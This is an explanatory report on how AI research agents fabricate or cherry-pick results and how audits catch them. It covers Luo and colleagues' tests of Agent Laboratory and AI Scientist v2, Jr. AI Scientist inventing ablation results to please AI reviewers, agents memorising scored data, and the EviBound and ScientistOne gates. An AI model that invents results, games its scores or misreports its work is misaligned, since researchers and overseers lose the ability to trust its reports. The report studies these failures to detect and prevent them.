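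Rerunning the code exposes some simulated results. Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* (2025), written by Claude Code, examines submission 295, a paper about a search for new catalysts. The paper reports that 82% of the candidates passed a stability test, which required an energy value below 0.05 electronvolts per atom. The function in the submitted code that should estimate this value instead returns a random number between 0 and 0.2. On average, a quarter of such numbers fall below 0.05, so a rerun would be very unlikely to give 82%.

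One comment in the catalyst code reads "Mock DFT results for demonstration" (DFT is a standard method for calculating the energies of materials). Submission 307, another of FabScore's examples, has typed-in scores and a comment about creating synthetic data for demonstration. These look more like placeholders that nobody replaced than attempts to deceive. A checker could search the code for words such as "mock", "dummy" and "demonstration" in a few minutes, but would miss any unlabelled placeholders.

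### Why the AI reviewers missed most of it

Chen and colleagues also checked whether the conference's AI reviewers had flagged the same faults. The 38 papers with detected fabrications contained 1,027 fabricated claims, and the AI reviews raised concerns about 142 of them (13.8%).

The reviewers did best on data fabrication, noticing 52% of the 27 cases, and worst on experiment fabrication, noticing 10% of 883. We would expect this if they read the paper but not the code. Of the 49 reviews that noticed a fabricated claim, 63% did so through a contradiction within the paper, and only 4% through a mismatch between the text and the code.

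Checking a paper for internal consistency catches some errors. In an example from Bianchi and colleagues, an AI reviewer noticed that the text gave a value of 0.0148 where a table gave 0.005. But a consistent paper can still report a success rate that no experiment produced.

The 86% is a share of claims and is weaker evidence about papers. The 38 papers had an average of 27 fabricated claims each. One faulty script can supply dozens of numbers, and a reviewer who overlooks it may miss them all. An AI model also decided whether a review covered a given claim, and Chen and colleagues report no human check of those decisions.

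Some of the AI reviewers also scored papers too highly. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave an average score of 4.23, compared with 2.30 from GPT-5, and described one paper as "technically flawless". The human expert who read the same paper suspected that the experiments were unfinished or that the paper showed only the favourable results.

*How Do Agents Fail on AutoResearch* (2026), a separate evaluation, documents a similar failure. An agent's report described a robustness check that catalogued 30 items from one historical text and 14 from another. The code contained no such catalogue, only about ten scores for each side, which the agent itself had assigned. An AI grader gave the report full marks.

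Access to the underlying files seems to help expose errors. *FARS* (2026) reports that giving reviewers the code, logs and raw outputs behind the system's papers exposed untraceable numbers and mismatches between paper and code. The developers were assessing their own system, but they had little reason to exaggerate its faults. The main obstacle to doing this everywhere is time. *The Story is Not the Science* (2026) points out that reviewers often lack the time or resources to run code even when they have it.

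The conference had AI audits of the submitted code, but it isn't clear what part they played in the decisions. The audit of the catalyst paper is dated 14 October, nine days after the conference was due to announce its decisions. Bianchi and colleagues do not mention code audits in their account of the reviewing.

### Few false alarms, unknown misses

To test FabScore, six people with experience in AI research checked its detections in 30 of the 144 papers. Two of them judged each detection separately and then agreed on a verdict. They confirmed 142 of the 144 detections, a precision of 98.6%. They could see FabScore's label and explanation as they worked, so some automation bias is possible. Even so, FabScore's detections are worth following up.

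The human evaluation did not measure how many fabrications FabScore missed. The evaluators checked only claims it had labeled fabricated, not those it had labeled "verified", because finding every fabrication in a paper by hand would have taken too long.

Some indirect evidence suggests that Claude Code's catch rate is well below 100%. Chen and colleagues also ran FabScore on the same 30 papers with OpenAI's coding agent Codex in place of Claude Code. Codex reported 337 fabrications, and the evaluators confirmed 270 of them. If both agents worked from the same list of claims, Claude Code missed at least 128 confirmed fabrications, and its catch rate was at most 142 out of 270, or 53%. The comparison is less exact if the agents divided the results into claims differently, which they may have done.

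The researchers chose Claude Code for the full study because it raised so few false alarms. That makes sense for a published fabrication rate, where each false alarm is an unfair accusation. Codex might be the better choice for an organisation that screens its own drafts. It produced 67 false alarms on the 30 papers, about two per paper, but in 54 of those cases the evaluators decided that the evidence was insufficient, and an author should probably look at such claims before submission anyway.

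### What the human co-authors did

Chen and colleagues conclude from the conference papers that AI-authored research cannot guarantee rigorous results even under human supervision. Their data do not support such a broad claim, because nobody recorded whether a person had checked any particular number. Supervision may have ranged from reading every script to reading only the abstract.

The authors' own grades suggest that people were often absent at the stages where a check would have mattered most. Bianchi and colleagues found that humans did more of the work on hypotheses and experimental design and left more of the data analysis and writing to AI. Someone who helps design a sound experiment will not find out that the agent replaced it with a random number generator unless they look at the code.

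*Why LLMs Aren't Scientists Yet* describes the human contribution to one accepted paper. The researchers estimate that the work was 95% autonomous. They chose the research ideas, adjusted the agents' prompts and toned down overoptimistic claims in the text. Toning down claims is worthwhile, since the agents had called some failed experiments successful, but it would not reveal a hardcoded result. The accepted paper also passed a code audit.

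Accepted papers had somewhat more human involvement than the submissions as a whole. AI did at least 95% of the work at every stage in 14.9% of accepted papers, compared with 23.3% of all submissions. This might mean that human help improves papers, or that stronger research teams both write better papers and do more of the work themselves. The Agents4Science *Paper Submissions* page is set up to show the grades for each stage beside the code audit result, so researchers could test whether human-led analysis goes with fewer mismatches. Chen and colleagues did not test this.

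The conference did not require human checks, so the 59.3% does not measure how often mandatory checks fail. Many mismatches remained even though people were allowed to check the work and had to disclose how much of it the AI did. A mandatory check would have to name a person and require them to read the code that computes each main result, ideally before anyone writes the paper.

Such a check could begin by confirming that the code and results are there. Agents4Science's *Detailed Code Audit Report* on submission 291 lists input data and result files but no executable code, although the paper's reproducibility statement claimed otherwise. According to Agents4Science's *Code Audit Report* on submission 197, the code actually computes the scores, but the results are missing. A named checker could have sent both submissions back within minutes.

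## Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2: results chosen after the fact

A checker who reads the script can tell whether it measures what the paper claims. Selective reporting is harder to find. If the agent tried several datasets, metrics or runs and reported the most favourable result, the number can still be traceable and the code sound.

### The best of many equal runs

The best of the five runs in the X-ray example scored 0.87, against a mean of 0.84. Their standard deviation, a measure of spread, is about 0.02. The runs differ only in their random starting settings, so the best guess for a sixth run is 0.84. On average, the best of several such runs scores

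mean + c × standard deviation

where c depends on the number of runs. If the scores follow a bell curve, c is about 1.16 for 5 runs, 1.87 for 20 and 2.51 for 100.

| Runs | Expected best score | Chance that at least one run reaches 0.87 |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.840 | 7% |
| 5 | 0.863 | 29% |
| 20 | 0.877 | 75% |
| 100 | 0.890 | Over 99% |

An agent that picks the best of 100 runs gains five percentage points without improving the model. The same happens if it tries 100 small changes that make no real difference.

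Picking the best run can be legitimate. Researchers usually divide their data into a training set, a validation set for choosing between versions, and a test set for one final measurement. If the agent picks a run by its validation score, the test score is still a fair measurement, because luck on the test images didn't affect the choice. If it picks by test score, the measurement is no longer fair, because the chosen run may have scored well partly by luck.

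The number of runs needed also depends on what the score is for. *Identical Runs, Different Results* (2026), a study of coding agents, found that a few attempts are enough to pick a good product, provided someone first checks that the attempts followed the rules. Ranking different set-ups took tens of runs. The gains were also smaller on data from a later year than on data from the year used for tuning.

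### Two older systems and an invented task

In *The More You Automate, the Less You See*, Luo, Kasirzadeh and Shah (2025) looked for this kind of selection in Agent Laboratory and AI Scientist v2, two open-source systems that take a machine learning project from idea to finished paper. AI Scientist v2 had already produced a paper that passed peer review at a conference workshop.

The error rates measured for both systems are out of date because the tests used 2025 language models, some of which are no longer available. *FML-bench* (2026) still includes AI Scientist v2 among the six agents it compares, but runs it on the newer GPT-5.4 and measures performance in a separate test at the end of each run. The 2025 tests are still useful because they show how to detect that results were chosen after the fact, even when every reported number is accurate.

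The researchers invented a task so that no model could have memorised the answers. Each item is a string of coloured shapes, and a hidden rule decides whether its label is "accept" or "reject". For example, a rule might require exactly three triangles and a red fourth symbol.

In the first test, each system had to choose 4 of 20 datasets for its experiments. The datasets ranged from easy to hard, but the researchers gave them random names and shuffled the list. The only clue to their difficulty was a "best previous score" for each dataset, which was higher for the easier ones. AI Scientist v2 made 47% of its selections from the easiest of five difficulty levels when it could see these scores, and 18% when it couldn't. Agent Laboratory took the first four datasets on the list in 82% of cases, which is a poor way to choose but doesn't favour good results because the list was shuffled.

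The instructions may have slightly encouraged AI Scientist v2's choice of datasets, since they called for ones that "align with your algorithm's strengths". It chose them before running any experiments, so reviewing its plan could have caught the problem.

### Noise that caps an honest score

The second test checked for leaked test data. The researchers flipped 20% or 30% of the test labels at random, so even a model that had learned the rule perfectly would match only 80% or 70% of them. A score well above that cap would suggest the model had seen the test labels.

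Luo and colleagues found no such leak in 20 runs of each system, but they found undisclosed changes to the data. Agent Laboratory exceeded the 70% cap once, reaching 71%, and its code in that run used only a subset of the data. In another run it generated its own dataset, and the logs record the reason as speeding up training or prototyping. Neither paper mentioned the change.

AI Scientist v2 cut down or replaced the dataset in five runs, and in four of them it reported an accuracy between 97% and 100%. Its papers sometimes did not mention the change. In ordinary research, nobody knows the highest score that is legitimately possible, so 97% might not look suspicious. A run check could still find the change by comparing the number of test items in the logs with the 10,000 in the plan.

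The study's experiments did not find that the systems peek at test data during training, although one account of the study, the online summary of a talk by Kasirzadeh (2025), *Hidden Pitfalls of AI Scientist Agents*, says that they do.

### Two valid metrics that disagree

For the third test, the researchers invented two metrics and gave no reason to prefer either. Shape-weighted accuracy gives each item a weight equal to the number of different shapes in it, from 1 to 4. Colour-weighted accuracy does the same with colours. Suppose a model gets an item with four shapes and one colour wrong, and an item with one shape and four colours right. Its shape-weighted accuracy is 1/(4 + 1), or 20%, and its colour-weighted accuracy is 4/(1 + 4), or 80%.

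The researchers then corrupted some of the test labels so that one metric fell further than the other. For example, when they corrupted the labels of items with many colours, a simple baseline model scored 66.6% on the shape metric and 61.6% on the colour metric. A system that cherry-picked would report only the higher score.

Luo and colleagues found no evidence of deliberate misuse, and their data mostly support this. In 80 runs, neither system reported the colour metric alone, even when it was the higher of the two. Agent Laboratory's reporting varied with the order in which its instructions listed the metrics. When the shape metric came first, the system reported only that metric in all 20 runs. When the colour metric came first, it reported both in 17 of 20 runs and only the shape metric in the other three. The shape metric was higher in all three, but three runs are too few to show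 a pattern.

AI Scientist v2 reported both metrics in 22 of 40 runs. In 16 runs it reported neither and used other measures, such as F1 score or training loss. The substitution may not have made the results look better, but it departed from the instructions, and someone reading only the paper could not tell.

### Swapped test scores

The last test gives the clearest evidence of selection. Both systems try several experiments and have a built-in step that picks the most promising one. For each system, Luo and colleagues took 20 projects with five candidate experiments each. Within each project, the candidates ranked in the same order on training, validation and test scores.

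The researchers ran the selection step on the original scores. They then reversed the test scores and left the other scores unchanged, so that the candidate with the best validation score now had the worst test score. A system that ignored test scores would have picked the same candidates as before. Each percentage below comes from 200 trials.

| System and test scores | Picked the best candidate on validation | Picked the worst candidate on validation |
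|---|---|---|
| Agent Laboratory, original | 78.5% | 1.0% |
| Agent Laboratory, reversed | 43.5% | 10.0% |
| AI Scientist v2, original | 82.0% | 0.0% |
| AI Scientist v2, reversed | 31.5% | 49.0% |

With the test scores reversed, AI Scientist v2 picked the candidate with the worst validation score about half the time. Only the test scores had changed, so they must have caused the shift.

It's less clear how much this inflates results in normal use, and the study did not measure the size of the effect in finished papers. Validation and test scores usually agree, so choosing by either one usually gives the same result. The harm is probably greatest when candidates are nearly equal, because luck on the test set then decides which one looks best.

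In a conference talk reported by Library Learning Space, Shah described both systems as making up data and "p-hacking", or running an experiment many times and reporting only the best outcome. The swap test shows a preference for high test scores, which makes p-hacking likely but isn't quite the same thing. The systems' developers do not appear to have replied publicly. Luo and colleagues advise caution in applying the results to other systems, since they tested only two.

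### Auditing the paper alone or the full record

Luo and colleagues then tested whether an AI auditor could find these problems. For each of the four, they assembled 200 projects, half of which had the problem. The auditor, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash, judged each project first from the paper alone and then from the paper, logs and code.

| Problem | Correct verdicts, paper alone | Correct verdicts, full record | Catch rate, paper alone | Catch rate, full record | False alarm rate, full record |
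|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Favourable datasets | 57.5% | 72.5% | 67% | 87% | 42% |
| Leaked test data | 45.5% | 80.0% | 47% | 83% | 22% |
| Misused metrics | 49.0% | 73.5% | 42% | 76% | 29% |
| Selection after the fact | 53.5% | 70.0% | 32% | 67% | 27% |

Guessing would give the right verdict 50% of the time, so the auditor was close to useless with the paper alone. With the full record, it caught 67% of the cases where results were selected after the fact, up from 32%, while false alarms barely changed (25% and 27%).

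Even with the full record, an organisation shouldn't treat a flag as proof. If 10 papers in a batch of 100 reported results chosen after the fact, the auditor would on average flag about 7 of them and miss 3, but it would also flag about 24 of the 90 sound papers.

The figures might be too high or too low for a real audit. The researchers planted some of the faults by hand and, for leaked data, changed the logs to match. Planted faults may be easier to spot than natural ones. But the published instructions for detecting selection end with a question about data leakage. If the auditor received that wording, the wrong question could have lowered its score. The study also added logs and code together, so it doesn't show how much either helps on its own.

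### Evidence from newer agents

Newer agents still select which results to report. In InnovationEval, Owen's 2026 evaluation, agents submitted the best scores from near-identical runs. If those runs differed only by chance, the submitted scores overstate what the agents' methods would achieve if run again.

Agents sometimes choose results after the fact because their instructions tell them to. *InnovatorBench* (2025), a set of research tasks, limits how often an agent may evaluate its work and tells it to save its highest-scoring result. An agent that obeys has done nothing wrong, but its score would mislead readers if a paper presented it as typical performance.

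Agents also differ in how far they will go to improve their scores. In *Autoresearch with Coding Agents* (2026), agents had to build a program that analyses recordings of Quran recitation. One frontier agent avoided changes that would not carry over to other data, even when this lowered its score. Another reduced its error by any available means, including memorising the rows that determined its score. Each agent behaved consistently across its runs. The study recommends testing on data that the agent can't access.

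*Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (2026) describes agents running on Claude Opus 4.8 that spent up to six days on the research questions of two unpublished papers. The original authors rejected both papers the agents produced. One reviewer wrote that the results "seem clearly a result of post hoc choices", according to R&D World's *AI agents with $3,000 budget flunk open-ended AI research assignment*. The agents had also used several AI review tools on their drafts, but they gave too much weight to the most lenient one and cited it in their final reports.

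Two papers are not much evidence, and the reviewers knew an AI had written them. *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research*, a post on AI as Normal Technology by members of the research team, acknowledges that the reviewers might also have preferred their own approach to the question.

A Russian news report, *Почти тысяча ИИ-агентов за 3 месяца создала научное сообщество с собственным журналом* (2026), describes a 12-week project in which almost 1,000 agents produced 936 studies with code and data. Failed experiments counted as much as successful ones, and agents publicly withdrew faulty claims. These practices should reduce the incentive to hide bad runs, although the report doesn't give how many runs the agents left out.

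### Asking agents to refute their own results

In *Sound Agentic Science Requires Adversarial Experiments*, Fa and Culjak (2026) propose using agents to attack claims as well as produce them. They gave two agents the same US health survey and told one to find that people with more vitamin D have fewer symptoms of depression, and the other to find no link. Both agents could choose which participants to include and which other factors to adjust for, as long as the choices were defensible.

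Both agents reached the results they were told to reach. The first found that an extra 10 units of vitamin D was associated with a depression score 0.045 points lower (95% interval 0.023 to 0.068 lower). The second found almost no difference, with a score 0.005 points higher for the same 10 units. But its interval ran from 0.050 lower to 0.060 higher, which includes the first agent's estimate, so the numbers conflict less than the conclusions do. The experiment shows how easily agents can select results, but not how often they do so unprompted.

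Fa and Culjak want every such claim to come with evidence of a serious attempt to disprove it. Researchers used to skip extra checks because they took time, they argue, but an agent that can produce an analysis with almost no effort can test it just as easily. Publishers could require a runnable analysis, and reviewers could then use an agent to try to disprove the main claim. Fa and Culjak add that reanalysing old data can't replace a new experiment.

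Current agents are probably not good at this. In *AI scientists produce results*, an April 2026 preprint, researchers annotated 619 reasoning tasks. Science News' *AI bots ignore evidence. Can we trust them with science?* reports that agents ignored evidence at least once in 68% of the tasks and used contradictory evidence to change their output only 26% of the time. *Propose, Critique, Falsify*, a benchmark of systems that check their own claims, found that models answered "uncertain" to avoid being wrong, and so failed to confirm many true claims.

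An agent could also try to refute its claim twenty times and report only the attempts that failed, so these attempts need a complete record too.

### Fixing the choice and keeping the history

A plan check can remove most of the opportunity to select results afterward if it fixes the dataset, the metric, the number of runs and the rule for choosing among those runs. It should also specify when the agent may use the test set.

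Someone then has to compare the plan with what happened. AI Scientist v2 dropped both specified metrics in 16 of 40 runs, and the agents in the 2026 study of unpublished papers did not follow explicit rules on exploration time, self-review and paper length.

A run check therefore needs the full history, including crashed runs, abandoned ideas and unused metrics. The list of runs should preferably come from a source the agent can't edit, such as the computing cluster's job records. Prime Intellect, an AI company, showed that a detailed public history is feasible by publishing the traces, scratchpads and a run-by-run ledger from a project in which agents tried to train a small language model in fewer steps.

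If an agent has chosen the best of many attempts, a rerun can show how much of its score was luck. *Agentic AutoResearch for Space Autonomy* (2026) describes an agent that reruns its best attempt with new random seeds. The agent counts an improvement only if the new result beats the baseline by at least twice the normal variation between runs and every seed meets the safety limits. In the X-ray example, where the baseline is 0.84 and the normal variation is 0.02, the rerun would have to reach 0.88, which is higher than the original 0.87.

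This matters most when the baseline is already strong. The differences between candidates are then often no larger than the noise in the evaluation, according to *Search Discipline for Long-Horizon Research Agents* (2026). *The Resolution Hypothesis* (2026) recommends publishing the evaluation noise and the variation between runs beside each score, so readers can judge whether a gain is real.

### Reading the logs

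The main drawback of checking the full record is the reading time. The team behind the two rejected papers spent over a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, far more than most organisations could spare for each document. Reading a random sample is faster but can easily miss one discarded run among hundreds.

CAISI, the US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation, had the same problem when it searched the logs of AI evaluations for cheating. It recommends starting with AI reviewers that flag too much and having people remove the false alarms. In its experience, the AI reviewers did better when given information about the task and examples of what to flag and what to ignore. It also combined verdicts from several models and had them cite message numbers, so that a person could go straight to the relevant part of the log.

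The same method should work for research logs if the AI reviewer is given the plan as its information about the task. The reviewer could flag any change of dataset, metric or stopping point that followed a disappointing result, and a person could read those passages. A script can first count the runs, datasets and metrics and compare the totals with the plan. This takes little time and would have found several of the substitutions in the 2025 tests.

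## Jr. AI Scientist and EviBound: numbers invented during writing, and gates that block them

A run check covers only the numbers that exist when the analysis ends. An agent can still invent new ones while it writes, for example when a reviewer asks for an experiment that nobody ran.

### Ablation studies that never took place

Miyai, Toyooka and colleagues (2025), in *Jr. AI Scientist and Its Risk Report*, saw this happen while building a research agent, Jr. AI Scientist, at the University of Tokyo. The agent starts from a published paper and its code, looks for a weakness in the method, changes the code until the results beat the original, and writes a paper about the improvement.

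The system then revises its draft in response to AI reviewers. In one example, a reviewer complained that the paper lacked thorough ablation studies, experiments that change or remove one part of a method to see how much it contributes. The experiments were over by then, but the writing agent often responded to such comments by making up ablation results, and the review score went up. The AI reviewers saw only the paper, so they couldn't tell that the new results didn't come from real experiments. Miyai and colleagues don't give figures for how often this happened or how far the scores rose.

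The Jr. AI Scientist researchers told the agent not to invent data or results, but it still tended to do so unless it also had enough real results in a clear format. Even with both measures, at least two of the three papers they released describe extra experiments that the agent never ran, even though one of the researchers had chosen the three from 18 drafts after examining the text, code and results.

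Two other published instructions may have made things worse. The agent that comments on drafts has to compare them with the result files, but it also has to suggest more compelling wording instead of flagging claims as overstated. If a comment calls for an impossible experiment, the revising agent must first try to present the gap as a strength. An organisation that copies the ban on invented data should probably leave those two instructions out.

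The invented experiments tended to appear in the ablation and analysis sections, which readers check less closely than the main results. For one of the three original papers, some of the unchosen drafts had higher review scores than the chosen one, but the researchers found more invented numbers and claims in them.

An unsupported comparison may contain no number. One of the released papers claims that its method beats the original at every setting of a certain parameter, but the researchers point out in a margin note that there are no results for the original method at those settings. Someone who checks a paper number by number would skip that sentence, so a release check should also cover comparisons made in words.

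### Why an earlier check misses them

Suppose the X-ray group checks its runs on Monday and traces every number in the draft on Tuesday. On Wednesday, an AI reviewer asks whether the contrast adjustment applied to the images makes any difference. The agent adds that "without contrast adjustment, accuracy falls from 0.84 to 0.80", although it never ran the model without the adjustment. Even perfect checks on Monday and Tuesday would have missed the 0.80, because the agent added it afterwards.

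Jr. AI Scientist seems to have the same gap. It revises the manuscript in three rounds of four steps each. The first step compares the manuscript with the result files, and the last responds to the AI reviewers. If the steps run in the order Miyai and colleagues list them, the system never compares the text with the results after its final response to the reviewers, even though it then shortens the paper to fit the page limit.

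Journal referees can create the same problem because they also ask for extra experiments, usually after the paper has passed its first release check. A resubmission therefore needs another release check. This can be quick because a script can compare the two versions and list every new or changed number. In the X-ray example, the list would contain only the 0.80. The checker should also read any sentence whose wording changed but whose numbers didn't.

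### An evidence contract for one number

*Evidence-Bound Autonomous Research (EviBound)* (Chen, 2025) proposes two automated gates to stop AI agents from reporting results that no run produced. The approval gate comes before the code runs. The agent writes an evidence contract listing what must exist after the run for the result to count. Three AI agents review the contract, and each must approve it with a confidence of at least 0.7. The gate rejects contracts with missing fields or placeholders such as "TBD".

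The verification gate comes after the run. A program queries MLflow, a tool that keeps records of experiments, and compares what it finds with the contract. For the accuracy without contrast adjustment, an invented contract in EviBound's format might contain the following:

| Field | Entry in the contract | What the program checks after the run |
|---|---|---|
| Run identifier | The ID of the run without contrast adjustment | A run with this ID exists |
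| Metric | Test accuracy, a decimal between 0 and 1 | The run logged this metric, and the value is in the range |
| Files | The trained model, the result file and the training log | All three files are there |
| Status | Finished | The run ended normally |

The made-up 0.80 would fail immediately because there is no such run. But if the agent does run the experiment and gets 0.83, that result satisfies the contract. The agent can still write 0.80 in the paper, because the program compares the logged value with the range and never with the text. Chen's introduction mentions a report with a claimed figure of 94.3% when the metrics file shows 76.2%. The published algorithm would block that claim only if 76.2% fell outside the range in the contract.

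The metric check is also optional. The program runs it only if the contract has a field called "required_metrics". In Chen's sample contract the field is called "metrics", so the program would skip the check if it read that contract exactly as written.

A contract for a reported number should therefore also include the setting that defines the condition (here, contrast adjustment switched off), the test data, and the number of runs averaged. A script can check all of these and compare the logged value with the number in the final text.

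If a metric falls outside its range, EviBound sends the task back so that the agents can revise the contract. The original criteria may have been wrong, but this lets the agents change them after seeing the result. A plan check should prevent that, so a person should approve any change to a contract once the run has started.

### EviBound's test on eight tasks

Chen tested the gates on eight short computing tasks, such as training a small model or exporting a chart. All three set-ups used Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which is now an old model. Chen counted a claim as false if the agent reported success but the required evidence was missing.

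| Set-up | False claims, as reported | Total running time |
|---|---|---|
| Prompts telling the agent to criticise its own work | 8 of 8 | 24 minutes |
| Verification gate only | 2 of 8 | 28 minutes |
| Both gates | 0 of 8 | 26 minutes |

With both gates, seven tasks passed. The approval gate blocked the eighth because its contract contained placeholders.

The fall from eight false claims to zero is less impressive than it looks, because logging was optional in the prompt-only set-up, so an agent could do the work and still have no evidence in MLflow. The two false claims in the middle row are also doubtful, since the verification gate blocked both in the detailed account of those tasks. By Chen's definition, that gate alone would then have let no false claims through. The approval gate may still help avoid wasted runs, but the experiment doesn't show that it makes reports more truthful.

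Eight tasks are also very few. Even if the true rate of false claims with both gates were 31%, a test of this size would find none about 5% of the time. Chen argues that one attempt at each task is enough because a logged run either exists or doesn't. Querying the same log again would give the same answer, but an agent that behaves well on one attempt may not do so on the next.

The paper also has inconsistencies that a release check should have caught. One table lists five verified tasks for the middle set-up, and another lists six. The paper describes the same task as loading a dataset in one place, training on MNIST (a collection of handwritten digits) in another, and recovering from an import error in a third. EviBound is best treated as a useful design, without relying on its error rates. Those rates also cover only missing runs and files, and a run with all its files in order can still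 produce a wrong number.

### ScientistOne and its audit of other systems

In *ScientistOne*, Meng, Dalvi Mishra and colleagues at Google (2026) apply a similar idea to individual claims. As it writes, their research agent, also called ScientistOne, builds a "chain of evidence" that links every number to a recorded output, every description of a method to the code, and every conclusion to the results it depends on. A program then compares each number with its linked log line, and the system rewrites or removes claims that fail.

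Meng and colleagues also audited 75 papers, 15 each from ScientistOne and four other systems. The papers dealt with five computer engineering problems, such as reducing the cost of sending data between clouds. To check each paper's main score, they reran the submitted code with the official scoring program. They accepted a difference of 1%, or more if the program's own results varied. They skipped this check for one problem because its score depends on hardware speed.

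| System | Main score reproduced | Described method matches the code |
|---|---|---|
| AI Scientist v2 | 5 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AutoResearchClaw | 5 of 12 | 3 of 15 |
| DeepScientist | 11 of 12 | 5 of 15 |
| AI-Researcher | 9 of 12 | 12 of 15 |
| ScientistOne | 12 of 12 | 14 of 15 |

Nearly all of DeepScientist's scores were reproducible, but two thirds of its papers described a different method from the one in the code, so rerunning the code to confirm a score is not enough to check a paper.

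The other systems' low scores don't always mean that a number was false. Some of AutoResearchClaw's programs crashed because the rerun lacked their helper files. In one AI Scientist v2 paper, the score fell from 26.26 to 22.34 because the rerun used default settings instead of tuned ones. The researchers were also comparing these systems with their own, and had to adapt them to these problems.

Human reviewers confirmed 22 score errors in the 75 papers. In 13 of them, the paper and the code measured the same thing but gave different values. Nine of these differences were below 5%, and all nine made the paper's results look better. If they were only random variation, some should have made the results look worse.

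Four of the 22 errors were real scores from the wrong run, all in papers by AI Scientist v2. In one, the submitted solution scored 22.79, but the paper reported 25.39, the score of an ablation. Meng and colleagues call this cherry-picking, although in one of the four cases the reported score was worse than the correct one. A query for the run that produced the 25.39 would succeed, because that run exists.

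ScientistOne's own papers contained 639 numerical claims, and its program matched 627 of them (98.1%) to the log. Most of the 12 failures were false alarms, such as the 80 in "80GB GPU". But the program accepts a difference of up to 5%. In the X-ray example, it would accept 0.87, the best of the five runs, even if the linked log line gave the mean, 0.84. The writing agent also chooses which log line to link to, so a match doesn't show that the agent chose the right line.

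ScientistOne removes the links from the finished paper. It would be better to also keep a copy with the links, so that a human checker doesn't have to search for each source again.

### Inserting numbers by script

An organisation could follow Alfaqeeh and colleagues' advice to insert results automatically in five steps:

1. The analysis script saves each result under a full name, such as "test accuracy, mean of five runs, no contrast adjustment", together with the run identifiers.
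2. After the run check, a person locks the result file and records its checksum, a short code that changes if anyone alters the file.
3. The author or agent writes the name of the result in the draft instead of its value.
4. A script fills in the values and rounds them whenever someone produces the document. It stops if a name is missing or the checksum has changed.
5. Another script lists every number in the text that did not come from the file, and a person checks those.

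Jr. AI Scientist does part of this. It converts its ablation results into tables automatically, and its instructions forbid the writing agent to change the values except by rounding. Miyai and colleagues say that this conversion greatly reduced copying errors, though they give no figures. The conversion did not stop the agent from describing experiments that never took place, because the agent could still write anything in the text around the tables. The fifth step is meant to catch such additions.

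Inserted numbers also stay up to date. If the group reruns the analysis and locks a new file, the abstract and the tables change together.

The script prevents copying errors, but it will still insert the wrong result if the draft names the wrong one, and it will also insert results from an unsound analysis. It could make a wrong choice harder to notice, since the abstract, table and conclusion would all agree.

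### What the gates leave to a person

Chen's system ran without human intervention, and the paper attributes research integrity to the system's architecture. An organisation with good gates still needs a human check, because the gates can't test whether a sentence cites the right run or whether the run's code measured the right thing.

Miyai and colleagues describe a result that was logged correctly but invalid. Jr. AI Scientist was trying to improve a method that separates images of known categories from images of unknown ones. The standard test processes the two groups in separate batches. The agent's code adjusted the scores using statistics from the whole batch, so the scores depended on which group the batch contained. This often improved the results, and a gate would have missed the error because the run had finished and the value matched the log. The researchers, some of whom had developed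 the original method, say an expert would see the mistake immediately. They expect such mistakes to continue even as coding agents improve.

In another example from ScientistOne's own work, one of the five problems was to rearrange a table so that a language model could reuse more of the text it had already processed. One submission's code shuffled the columns differently in different blocks of rows and then restored the original headings, which left values under the wrong headings. The official scoring program accepted the result because it counts rows and characters but doesn't check which column a value is in.

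Only one of the five AI judges that examined the code for such violations flagged it. The audit required three votes to record a violation, so it recorded none for ScientistOne. People reviewed the papers that the audit flagged, but nobody measured how many faults the audit missed.

*Autonomous Research Agents* likewise concludes that completing a task doesn't establish that the result is valid. EviBound sends a task to a person only after the agents have used up their attempts to fix it. Errors in results that pass the gates are harder to catch, so a person should also inspect the run and the code behind each main result.

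For the remaining results, the checker can use the flags as a guide if the threshold is low enough. In Meng and colleagues' audit, a threshold of one vote would have sent only five more of the 45 papers from ScientistOne, DeepScientist and AutoResearchClaw to a person. Two of the five contained the column trick.

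## How many errors human checkers find by reading and by rerunning

Sending a doubtful result to a person helps only if that person can find the error. Researchers were measuring how well people find errors long before AI agents wrote papers, usually by planting a known number of errors in a document and counting how many the checkers reported. Catch rates range from about 5% to more than 80%, depending on the kind of error, the number of checkers, and whether they can see how each number was produced.

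### Medical reviewers and planted errors

For *Effect on the quality of peer-review of blinding reviewers*, Godlee et al. (1998) added eight weaknesses to a paper that a medical journal had already accepted. They sent it to 420 of the journal's reviewers, and 221 returned a report. On average, a report commented on two of the eight weaknesses.

The trial mainly tested two changes to peer review. Some reviewers didn't see the authors' names, and some had to sign their reports. Neither change affected how many weaknesses the reviewers found. The result for signatures suggests that people don't check more carefully just because their name will be on the report, which is discouraging for any checkpoint that relies on signatures. But a reviewer who signs a report risks much less than an executive who signs a regulatory filing.

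A larger trial at the British Medical Journal (BMJ) had similar results. In *What errors do peer reviewers detect* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2008), 607 reviewers received three test papers during the study, each with nine major and five minor errors of method. The reviewers found an average of 2.58 of the nine major errors in the first paper, 2.71 in the second and 3.0 in the third, or 29% to 33%.

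Between the first and second papers, one group of reviewers attended a full day of training, another received a self-study package, and the rest had no training. *Effects of training on quality of peer review* (Schroter, Black and colleagues, 2004) reports that the untrained group found an average of 2.13 of the nine major errors in the second paper, compared with 2.96 after the training day and 3.14 after self-study. By the third paper, about six months after the training, there was no longer clear evidence of a benefit. Cochrane, an organisation that summarises medical evidence, reviewed ten studies and concluded that training may slightly improve error detection.

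These catch rates may understate how many errors reviewers can find, because a reviewer who has found enough to reject a paper has little reason to continue. In a letter to Times Higher Education, one reviewer in a BMJ experiment with eight planted errors recalled listing three fatal flaws and offering to look more closely if the journal wanted more. Someone checking figures before release can't stop after finding a few errors, because the remaining figures will still be released.

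### A published trial with 39 contradictions

In *Difficulty in detecting discrepancies in a clinical trial report* (2015), Cole, Shun-Shin and colleagues asked 260 people, from medical students to professors, to look for discrepancies in the tables and figures of a published study of a heart treatment. The study already contained 39 discrepancies, meaning statements or results that could not both be true. For example, one measurement fell from 1,546 to 1,539, a change of −7, but the table gave the change as −29.3.

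The readers missed 95.3% of the discrepancies, and 62% of the readers found none. Most readers (82%) missed even the easiest one. Nobody noticed that the results implied a patient with a heart failure class of −24.8, on a scale with no negative values.

Half of the readers were medical students, and the median time spent was 20 minutes. More experience and time didn't help much. Readers who had published research and spent at least 20 minutes still found only 11.5% of the discrepancies.

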